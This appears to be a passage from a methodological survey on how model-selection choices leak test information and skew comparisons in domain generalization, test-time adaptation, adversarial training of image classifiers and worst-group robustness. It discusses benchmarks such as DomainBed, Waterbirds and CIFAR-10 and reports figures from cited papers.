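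Yu and colleagues chose models by test accuracy, so their figures include both the item leak (from selecting on the test images themselves) and the condition leak (from selecting on the test domain). The item leak is probably smaller, because these datasets average about 15,000 or more images per domain. Their proposal reduces the condition leak but doesn't remove it, and it needs datasets with many domains.

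They also point out that test-domain information can leak even when a researcher follows DomainBed's official procedure. The researcher can use the test domain to find which learning rates work, narrow the search space to those, and then run training-domain validation as prescribed.

### Validation data from a third set of conditions

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, offers a compromise: its validation data come from conditions that appear in neither the training data nor the test data. For satellite photographs of land use, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 onwards. A researcher can then choose a model by its performance under a shift without using data from the test conditions.

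Such a split works if the two shifts have something in common. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) builds such a case by adding to patient records a feature that copies the label, except that it is wrong with a probability that depends on the domain. In one version the probabilities were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the training domains, 0.5 in the validation domain and 0.9 in the test domain. At 0.5 the feature carries no information about the label, so a network that relies on it does badly on the validation data. This shows the researcher that the feature is unreliable, but not that it will be reversed in the test domain. Even so, the eight methods compared showed only limited gains over ERM, and only when the misleading correlation was strong. On real chest X-rays from several hospitals, none improved on ERM consistently.

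A model can't learn from a domain held out for validation. A researcher with data from three hospitals may get a better model by training on all three than by training on two and using the third to choose among the resulting networks.

A researcher who has only the training domains could try to make better use of them. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested this with small image networks, measuring the test accuracy of all 64 configurations in each of eight tasks from two benchmarks, Office-Home and VLCS (photographs from four collections). Ordinary pooled validation ranked the configurations fairly well; its average rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on Office-Home. The configuration it chose was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64. Leave-one-domain-out validation had a higher correlation on Office-Home, but its choices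 were 2.1 points below the best across the two benchmarks. A high correlation over all 64 mostly reflects that poor configurations score poorly in validation, and is weaker evidence about the order of the top few.

From these results Zaveri designed a combined rule. It keeps the 16 configurations with the best pooled validation scores and picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out average minus the standard deviation across domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before training anything on two new datasets with 14 test domains. On average it beat pooled validation by 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96, and it did better in five domains and worse in nine. In all 14, the configuration it picked had a better leave-one-domain-out score than the one pooled validation picked, but this did not lead to a reliable gain in the test domain.

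Zaveri's rule uses no test labels when it runs, but its design depended on test results from VLCS and Office-Home. Its results on those two datasets would therefore have been affected by test-data leakage, so the new datasets were necessary.

### Large pretrained models

Most networks in this field start from *pretrained* parameters, already fitted to a large general dataset, and this adds a leak that no selection rule controls. Yu and colleagues show that networks pretrained on ImageNet with its labels may already contain much information about the test domain. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and retraining the whole network gave 65.5%, so learning more from the training domains lowered accuracy. With a network pretrained on ImageNet images without labels, retraining the last layer gave 43.4% and retraining the whole network gave 57.3%.

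When Yu and colleagues switched to label-free pretraining and used two test domains at a time where the dataset allowed it, the ranking of methods changed. Fishr fell from third to eighth, RSC rose from seventh to second, and SWAD stayed first. Because they made both changes at once, the new ranking doesn't show how much each contributed. For comparing methods, they recommend label-free pretraining or no pretraining. Someone who only wants an accurate model should use the strongest pretrained network available.

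Work from 2025 has mostly adopted the DomainBed rules without testing whether they suit large pretrained models. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) follows the DomainBed procedure but searches a grid of up to 240 combinations for each dataset, compared with DomainBed's 20. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compares its method with others based on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. It uses oracle selection for Colored MNIST, which is understandable because ordinary validation can't work there, and training-domain validation for Office-Home. The two results therefore assume different access to test-domain data.

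Practice also varies outside work on large models. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from body sensors, relies mainly on training-domain validation. It also reports oracle results, with a warning that they may be optimistic. *PEER pressure* (2025) trains on a single domain, so it cannot hold one out for validation. It states that it tunes its hyperparameters on the test data, "following prior works". It also repeats the comparison with two validation sets that need no test data, one from the training domain and one of artificially altered images, and its method still beats the baselines.

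The evidence from 2026 comes from smaller networks. Zaveri used ResNet-18, an image network already common in 2016, and retrained only its last part for 200 steps. It seems to be an open question whether training-domain validation ranks configurations of today's large models equally well.

### Tuning methods that adapt without labels

*Test-time adaptation* methods adjust a trained model while it is in use, learning from the unlabelled inputs it receives. Many of them make the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers. If the learning rate is too high, the model can end up confidently giving the same answer to every input.

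By definition, people who use such a method have no labels from the new conditions to tune it with. Cygert and colleagues found that most papers list their final hyperparameters without saying how they chose them, and that a 2023 benchmark used oracle selection. They tested seven methods on five datasets, using several ways to choose hyperparameters without test labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the methods on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial defects such as noise and blur. The model without adaptation scores 18.0%.

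| Method | Oracle | 100 labelled test images | Accuracy on original data after adapting | Settings tuned on another dataset | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 36.0 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| TENT | 31.4 | 30.3 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 1.5 |
| MEMO | 25.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.6 |

EATA is clearly ahead only with oracle selection. With settings from another dataset, it does worse than no adaptation. EATA has more hyperparameters than TENT, and the study tried 16 configurations of it against eight of TENT, so oracle selection had more EATA configurations to choose from. Across all five datasets, EATA ranked second under oracle selection and TENT sixth, but TENT did better than EATA under four of the five label-free rules.

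Choosing models by entropy failed for EATA and TENT because both methods already minimise entropy, so a model that has collapsed to one confident answer looks ideal. Accuracy on the original data reliably identified collapsed models, but it usually missed the best settings, and some users won't have access to that data for privacy reasons.

Settings chosen using labels for 100 random test images usually performed within a point of the oracle's. This is a condition leak, but a user could do the same by labelling 100 images, so a paper can fairly report the result as performance with 100 labels.

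Settings that worked on a short run could fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the test images ten times, TENT with settings from another dataset scored 28.7% on CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, compared with 60.4% with the oracle's settings. On a different dataset, AdaContrast fell to 7.4% under a selection rule that had matched the oracle on the shorter run. MEMO avoids the problem by returning to the original model after every image, which makes it about ten times slower than the others.

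## How does checkpoint choice change comparisons of defences against adversarial examples?

A network can resist attacks fairly well halfway through training and much less well at the end, so two papers that stop training at different points can report very different results for the same defence.

The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which means training on inputs altered to cause errors. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the error after an attacker has done its worst to each one:

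minimise over θ: the sum, over training examples (x, y), of the largest loss on (x + δ, y) for any permitted alteration δ

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its label, and the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers approximate the worst alteration with an attack called *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

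1. Start from a random alteration within the limit.
2. For each colour value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it a small step in that direction.
3. If a value has gone past the limit, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in the version known as PGD-10.

The network learns from the altered images. Researchers usually run the same kind of attack on the test images to estimate robust error.

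### Robust error falls, then rises

In ordinary deep learning, people often train for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling or level off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can instead raise robust test error. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, dividing the learning rate by ten after passes 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting*.

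Accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal this loss of robustness. The same network's test error on those images was 13.9% at its most robust checkpoint and 13.4% at the end of training. Someone who picked the checkpoint by validation accuracy on unaltered images would probably choose a late one and lose most of the robustness.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset they tried. The table lists robust test error in per cent. A per-pixel limit caps the change to each colour value, and an overall limit caps the combined size of all the changes.

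| Dataset | Limit | Lowest during training | End of training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Per pixel | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | Overall | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Per pixel | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Overall | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Per pixel | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Overall | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | Per pixel | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
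| ImageNet | Overall | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows are less reliable than the others. For these, Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had released instead of starting from scratch, and the error varied a lot from pass to pass. The lowest error in every row is also slightly too low, because it is the minimum of many noisy test scores.

Robust overfitting was hard to get rid of. Larger networks had lower robust error, but the gap between their best and final checkpoints remained. Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of abruptly smoothed the learning curve but made the best checkpoint worse.

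A short training run can avoid robust overfitting. With a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, 50 epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell gave a final robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). Robust overfitting returned when training ran for too many epochs. Limiting the length of training is therefore a form of early stopping, and a paper that lists "50 epochs" among its settings may have used early stopping without describing it that way.

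### The TRADES comparison

TRADES is a 2019 defence that penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and for its altered version. The TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which was generally seen as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. Its code cuts the learning rate after 75 passes through the training data and stops one pass later, near the point of lowest robust error. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%.

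They then gave plain adversarial training the same advantage by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error. With the same architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper, it reached 42.3% robust test error, slightly lower than the published TRADES result.

Their own version of the attack was a little stronger and raised the robust error of both best checkpoints by about a percentage point. The table shows robust error in per cent for both methods under both stopping rules, using the stronger attack for the best checkpoints.

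| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES | 45.0 | 50.6 |

Comparing TRADES at its best with plain adversarial training at the end makes TRADES look 6.4 points better. The opposite comparison makes it look 7.4 points worse. When both methods follow the same rule, they are within two points of each other. (The paper lists 50.6% next to both the 44.1% and the 45.0%, so it is unclear which attack produced it. The difference at the end of training is too small to interpret anyway.)

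### Test-set selection and unequal stopping

Rice and colleagues chose these checkpoints on the test set, and they acknowledge that this leaks test information. To find out how much it matters, they held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a smaller network on the rest and kept the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint according to the test set.

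The difference can be as small as 0.2 points even though the sampling noise on 1,000 images has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Checkpoints from one run share most of that noise, and robust error moves by several points after the learning rate drops, so even a small split can show roughly where to stop. The 0.2-point figure comes from a single run, so the true difference could easily be somewhat larger or smaller.

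Stopping only one method early had a much larger effect. The published robust error for TRADES, which was stopped early, is 43.4%, 8 points lower than the 51.4% for plain adversarial training without early stopping. Plain adversarial training improves by at least as much when it is stopped early too.

A clean validation split does not prevent this mistake. A researcher could choose her method's checkpoint on held-out training images, run the baseline for the full 200 passes and score both on an untouched test set. Both scores would be unbiased, but the comparison would still favour her method by about 8 points.

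Early stopping also changed the assessment of several standard remedies for overfitting. Rice and colleagues tuned each remedy and trained to the end. The robust error was 48.8% with Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, 49.1% with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, and 53.0% and 55.2% with two penalties on large parameters. Early stopping alone, using the 1,000 held-out images, gave 46.9%. Combining a remedy with early stopping rarely helped much, except when the remedy was extra training data. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier lowered the error to 40.2%.

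### Weight decay can matter more than the defence

Papers differ in when they stop training and in many other settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings used by 21 published defences on CIFAR-10. Training lasted from 30 to 300 passes over the training data, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and constant initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. Only two of the 21 stopped training early. Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, was 0.0001 in four papers, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

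They then varied these settings one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one large network. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error. AutoAttack is a fixed combination of four attacks that is stronger than PGD-10 and needs no tuning.

| Weight decay | Plain, unaltered images | Plain, PGD-10 | Plain, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 | not listed |
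| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 50.9 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 53.8 |

Weight decay changed robust accuracy by up to 7 points but hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers who copied a weight decay value from ordinary training, or tuned it for accuracy on unaltered images, would have had no reason to notice its effect on robust accuracy.

TRADES beats plain adversarial training by 2.2 points when both use a weight decay of 0.0002, and by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. But the original TRADES code used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain adversarial training. With those values, plain adversarial training leads by 1.3 points. Rice and colleagues used the same checkpoint rule for both methods but probably not the same weight decay, which may be why plain adversarial training came out slightly ahead in their comparison. If the two weight decays were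 swapped, TRADES would lead by 5.1 points.

Other settings also affected robustness. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 images without changing the learning rate lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 56.6% to 50.2%, and raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the loss. On a smaller network, replacing the usual training algorithm with Adam, a popular alternative, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. Warming up the learning rate made almost no difference.

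The effect of weight decay depends on the method, so a reader cannot correct old comparisons by adding the same number of points to every method. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points to plain adversarial training, but only 1.1 and 1.4 points to two faster variants. Pang and colleagues also warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

### Later changes to the recipe

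One of the conclusions about early stopping turned out to depend on the training recipe. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined altered training images with *weight averaging*, which uses a running average of the network's parameters during training as the final network. MixUp's best single checkpoint was clearly less robust than that of the standard recipe, which only shifts the images by a few pixels. With averaging, MixUp was more robust than the standard recipe. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, did best, with about 3 points more robust accuracy than the standard recipe.

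Rebuffi and colleagues think averaging weights across checkpoints helps most when successive checkpoints stay about equally good. Under the standard recipe, robust overfitting makes later checkpoints worse, which lowers the average. CutMix prevents this decline, so the average keeps improving. Rice and colleagues were therefore right that techniques such as CutMix add little to the best single checkpoint, but that did not settle whether they are useful. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that robust overfitting disappeared with 500,000 extra images, so checkpoint choice probably matters less for defences trained on large amounts of additional data.

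*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) addresses inconsistent settings by training about twenty methods of *fast adversarial training* with the same architecture and training recipe. Most of these methods save time by replacing the repeated steps of PGD with a single step. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 or 2,000 held-out training images, and averages each result over three random seeds.

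Even in this benchmark, the comparison depends on how the baseline is trained. The benchmark includes plain PGD training with and without weight averaging. Without weight averaging, the baseline reaches 44.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 14 of the 19 fast methods beat it by at least one percentage point. With weight averaging, the baseline reaches 50.5% and none of the fast methods beats it. The best of them reaches 50.1%, in less than half the training time. According to the paper, the other methods all use weight averaging, so the second comparison is the fair one. It supports the claim that fast methods are nearly as robust for much less compute, but not that they are more robust on CIFAR-10.

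The baseline without averaging is also about 4 points weaker than the one Pang and colleagues trained in 2020 with a similar small network and the same weight decay. This may be partly because the benchmark changes the learning rate gradually, and Rice and colleagues got worse best checkpoints when they did that.

Pan and Yao argue that techniques applied to every method cannot give any of them an advantage. A shared recipe does rule out deliberate favouritism, but the earlier results make their claim doubtful, since weight decay and weight averaging each helped some methods much more than others.

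### Default settings for rivals

Another approach is to use one fixed group of settings for the new method everywhere. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, do this for a fast method that adjusts the size of its single attack step during training. They argue that a method needing many trial runs is no longer fast. For rival methods, they started from the original papers' settings and adjusted them where this seemed to help. They say they spent at least as much time on many of these searches as on their own method.

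SORA's largest lead is on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images from colorectal cancer, where it reaches 35.5% under AutoAttack and both N-FGSM and AAER reach 1.9%. But the researchers also used PathMNIST to set two of SORA's three hyperparameters. In their sweep, SORA's PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST ranged from 19.9% to 46.9% depending on the settings. Their results for N-FGSM use its default settings, which gave 18.8% against PGD-10. Halving its step size raised this to 37.1% but lowered its CIFAR-10 result by 9 points. When tuned for PathMNIST, ELLE reached 44.2%, compared with an average of 43.6% for SORA, but it was 7 points less accurate on unaltered images.

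TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, is a better test of default settings because the researchers did not tune any method further on it. N-FGSM had higher AutoAttack accuracy than SORA on all four networks, by about a percentage point on average, while SORA was more accurate on unaltered images. Teymourian and colleagues disclose most of this, including the sweeps, and acknowledge that tuned rivals can sometimes come close. Their case that SORA works well without tuning is reasonable, but the PathMNIST results are weak evidence for it.

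### When the attack is too weak

A poorly tuned baseline makes a new defence look better than it is. Testing with a weak attack does too, because it underestimates robust error. The problem gets worse when researchers also use the weak attack to train the defence or choose its settings, because they may then select a network that resists only that attack.

Training against the single-step attack FGSM is an extreme example. FGSM changes every colour value once, usually by the full permitted amount. Networks trained against it can suddenly lose almost all resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Teymourian and colleagues report for five kinds of network on PathMNIST.

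| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 60.3 | 87.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| FGSM | 36.5 | 80.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| NuAT | 82.7 | 66.5 | 25.7 | 10.4 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 55.6 | 43.6 | 35.5 |
| PGD-10 | 77.6 | 57.6 | 54.5 | 50.7 |

Someone who used FGSM to choose among these networks would pick the first, which has almost no resistance to AutoAttack. The FGSM-trained network is also more than twice as accurate on attacked images as on unaltered ones, a clear sign that the measurement is flawed.

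Testing at several limits on perturbation size can also show that an attack overstates robustness. Everything an attacker may do under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows. Yet a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM scored 38% against FGSM at a limit of 3/255 and 91% at 5/255. Against PGD it scored less than 1% at both limits.

Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting need different checks. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack can reveal catastrophic overfitting even on the training images. Robust overfitting happens under the same attack used in training, and only held-out images reveal it. A researcher choosing a checkpoint therefore needs both held-out images and an attack other than the one used in training.

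A somewhat weak attack does little harm to a comparison if it overstates the robustness of every defence equally. When Rice and colleagues used a stronger attack, the robust error of TRADES and plain adversarial training rose by 0.9 points each, and their order stayed the same. But the difference in measured accuracy between a weaker and a stronger attack often varies by method. Pang and colleagues tested a technique that stops the training attack early on some images. It raised accuracy on unaltered images by 4 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points under PGD-10, but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

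Pan and Yao's results show how much a ranking can depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the SSAT method scores 52.4% against PGD-10 and 38.3% against AutoAttack. PGD training with weight averaging ranks seventh under PGD-10 and first under AutoAttack.

Selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy can also miss a failed network. ELLE's three runs averaged 50.7% accuracy against PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but 32.5% against AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. One of the three networks must therefore have had almost no resistance to AutoAttack, despite more than 46% accuracy against PGD-10.

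Reported robustness is more trustworthy when the final attack is stronger than the one used for selection. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two networks for each setting and used a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 held-out images to choose the checkpoint and the better network. They then scored the chosen network on the test images with AutoAttack's main components and a further strong attack. A network that resists only the selection attack gets a poor final score. The weaker attack may still select a poor checkpoint, so it makes sense to run the stronger attack on the held-out images too, at least for the last few candidates.

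The final attack also stops being independent if a researcher keeps changing her defence until its AutoAttack score on the test images improves. She is then tuning on the test set and fitting her defence to one collection of attacks. According to Pang and colleagues, attacks designed for a specific defence have eventually got past most proposed defences. AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every network, so even a good score on fresh images shows only that those particular attacks failed.

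## How do group labels in the validation set affect comparisons of worst-group accuracy?

Researchers who train defences against adversarial examples can always attack their own held-out images to measure something close to the number they will report. Researchers working on rare groups can compute worst-group accuracy only if their examples have group labels, which are often missing. Many methods therefore claim to work without group labels, but a good number of these still use them to choose hyperparameters or a checkpoint.

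### Waterbirds

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background predicts the kind of bird very well. This is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data that is unrelated to what makes the label correct and may not hold elsewhere.

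Bird and background together define four groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give their sizes in the training set:

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is the lowest test accuracy among the four groups. A network that classified images only by their background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

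In Waterbirds, the 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images mix the backgrounds evenly, so a network that classifies birds by background alone would get only about half of them right. The validation set is therefore unusually helpful for choosing a model, but using it this way leaks information about the test conditions, even if nobody looks at the group labels.

### Who uses which labels

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sort experiments by whether group labels are available in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, or in neither. They call the last setting the hardest and most realistic.

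*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) uses labels in both. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: the largest, over groups g, of the average loss on the training examples in g

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails with large networks if nothing else changes. Such a network can fit every training example, so the loss is near zero in all groups and reweighting them has little effect. With unusually strong weight decay or early stopping, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points. The method's success therefore depends on the weight decay strength and the stopping point, which researchers choose with validation data.

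*Just Train Twice* (JTT) needs no group labels for training. It first trains a network briefly with ERM. That network's mistakes should mostly be examples that break the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. JTT then trains a second network on data in which those mistakes are repeated several times. Researchers usually choose how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its mistakes by trying several values and keeping those with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set.

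Last-layer retraining, usually called *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), starts from an ordinary ERM network, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on held-out data with groups of equal size. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists DFR, like JTT, as using group labels only in the validation data. But DFR uses the labels in half of the validation set to fit parameters, so those examples are training data.

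Plain ERM needs no group labels, but a researcher can still use them to choose its learning rate or checkpoint. Doing so greatly affects how well ERM performs as a baseline.

Some methods that use no group labels anywhere still benefit from group-balanced data. Ye and colleagues' method fits its last layer on half of the validation set using only class labels and reaches 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. That result is fair for the stated setting, but the Waterbirds validation images already show each kind of bird on both backgrounds. DFR probably benefits in the same way in Yang and colleagues' setting without group labels, where it balances classes instead of groups. It scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, where no other method exceeded 77.5%, but it had no lead on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender.

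### Results from different settings in one table

Researchers often copy baseline results from earlier papers, which may have used different settings. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, took their ERM and group DRO figures from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and Garg and colleagues took theirs from other papers. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained ERM and group DRO themselves and used group labels to select the models for both. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

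| Source of the figures | ERM, Waterbirds | Group DRO, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | Group DRO, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.1 | 79.7 | 86.9 |
| Garg and colleagues | 63.3 | 90.7 | 40.3 | 89.3 |
| Park and colleagues | 69.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, no group labels | 69.1 | 73.1 | 57.6 | 68.3 |

Group DRO leads ERM on Waterbirds by 1.6 points in the first row and 27.4 in the second. The experiments probably differ in more than selection, including how long the networks trained and how many settings each method was tried with, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. It does show that the ERM baseline on Waterbirds varies between experiments.

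A new method's lead depends on which baseline result its authors copy. Park and colleagues' method, which trains on group labels as group DRO does, reaches 91.2% on Waterbirds. That is 12.6 points above the group DRO figure in their own table but only half a point above the one Garg and colleagues list.

### Removing the labels from selection

Idrissi and colleagues measured the effect of selection directly. They compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments. They tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method on each dataset and ran every combination five times.

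Four of the methods only balance the data. Two balance classes and two balance groups, either by discarding examples from the larger ones until all are the same size or by sampling more often from the smaller ones.

They chose the hyperparameters and the stopping point twice on the validation set, first by worst-group accuracy and then by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data, averaged over the four datasets. I calculated the last column from the drops they report.

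| Method | Trains on group labels | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |
| Discarding, by group | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Resampling, by group | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Resampling, by class | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Discarding, by class | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |

Without group labels for model selection, every method lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy, and the ranking changed. JTT was slightly ahead of ERM when both had the labels and 3.5 points behind when neither did. Group DRO lost first place to a method that discards data.

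ERM selected with group labels also beat group DRO selected without them, by 73.5% to 65.6%, even though group DRO had labels for the entire training set. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. A comparison between JTT selected with group labels and ERM selected without them therefore mostly measures the effect of the labels. In this experiment, selecting with group labels added about 16 points to ERM, and JTT itself added 0.6.

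The balancing results also show the risk of comparing against weak baselines. On Waterbirds, discarding images until every group has 56 leaves only 224 for training, yet this gave the highest score of the seven methods, 89.1%. The differences between the three methods that train on group labels were mostly within run-to-run noise, except on MultiNLI, where group DRO led by more than 8 points.

### Selecting by class instead of by group

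There may be better ways than average accuracy to select models without group labels. Yang and colleagues looked for one in a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm, then retrained with the best setting using three random seeds. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

Their preferred substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, which requires only class labels. To test it, they compared the checkpoint each rule would pick from a recorded training run with the one an oracle would pick based on worst-group accuracy. The table shows how far each rule fell short of the oracle, in percentage points of worst-group accuracy on test data.

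| Selection rule | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

This experiment varied only the stopping point. But when they used worst-class accuracy for the whole selection process, dropping the validation group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average across all the methods. Ye and colleagues report a similar result for BAM, which has its own class-based selection rule. Its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 71.2% with group labels for selection and 70.8% without.

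When no method could use group labels, JTT also lost nearly all of its advantage over ERM, averaging 60.1% across the 12 datasets compared with ERM's 59.9%. Group DRO, which treats each class as a group in this setting, averaged 64.5%, and DFR averaged 66.2%.

Worst-class accuracy works when low accuracy on the neglected group comes with low accuracy on its whole class. On CelebA, blond people make up 15% of the training images and blond men less than 1%, and a network that rarely predicts "blond" will do badly on both. But suppose the two classes are equally large, and the shortcut gives the right answer for 98% of the examples in each. A network that uses only the shortcut then has a worst-class accuracy of 98% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. No rule based only on class labels can detect this failure from such validation data.

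### When the worst group is small

Group labels don't guarantee a good choice either, because the rarest group often has few validation examples. Suppose the worst group has 100 validation examples and the networks' average accuracy on it is 80%. Sampling noise then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. Suppose also that the networks' true accuracies on this group have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the researcher picks the network with the highest measured accuracy out of thirty.

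By the selection-bias formula, the winner will appear 8.4 points above the average network, but about 0.5 of those points will be real. With 6,400 examples, the winner's lead was 2.3 points, of which 1.8 were real. Trying more configurations helps little when the score is as noisy as in the first case.

The calculation assumes that the networks' errors are independent, which exaggerates the bias. If all thirty networks share half of the noise variance, the winner's lead is 6.1 points, and 0.7 points of that lead are real.

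Taking the minimum over groups biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward, while choosing the best of many networks biases it upward. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups, with 100 validation examples in each. At least one group will probably score below its true accuracy, so the lowest of the four scores averages about 76%. Choosing the best of thirty such networks raises the reported score to a point or so above the winner's true worst-group accuracy. The two errors nearly cancel in the reported score, but this doesn't improve the choice of network, and less than a point of the winner's lead reflects a real difference in accuracy.

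Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately created an extreme version of this problem. To mimic medical settings, where data are scarce, they used only 800 training images and 200 validation images for four of their five image datasets. This left eight training images and two validation images in each class-and-shortcut combination that breaks the pattern.

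They trained a small network with ERM on each dataset and then tried to correct it with group DRO, DFR and three newer methods. For all but one of these methods, they selected models by the average of the four group accuracies. If a group has two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average by 12.5 points.

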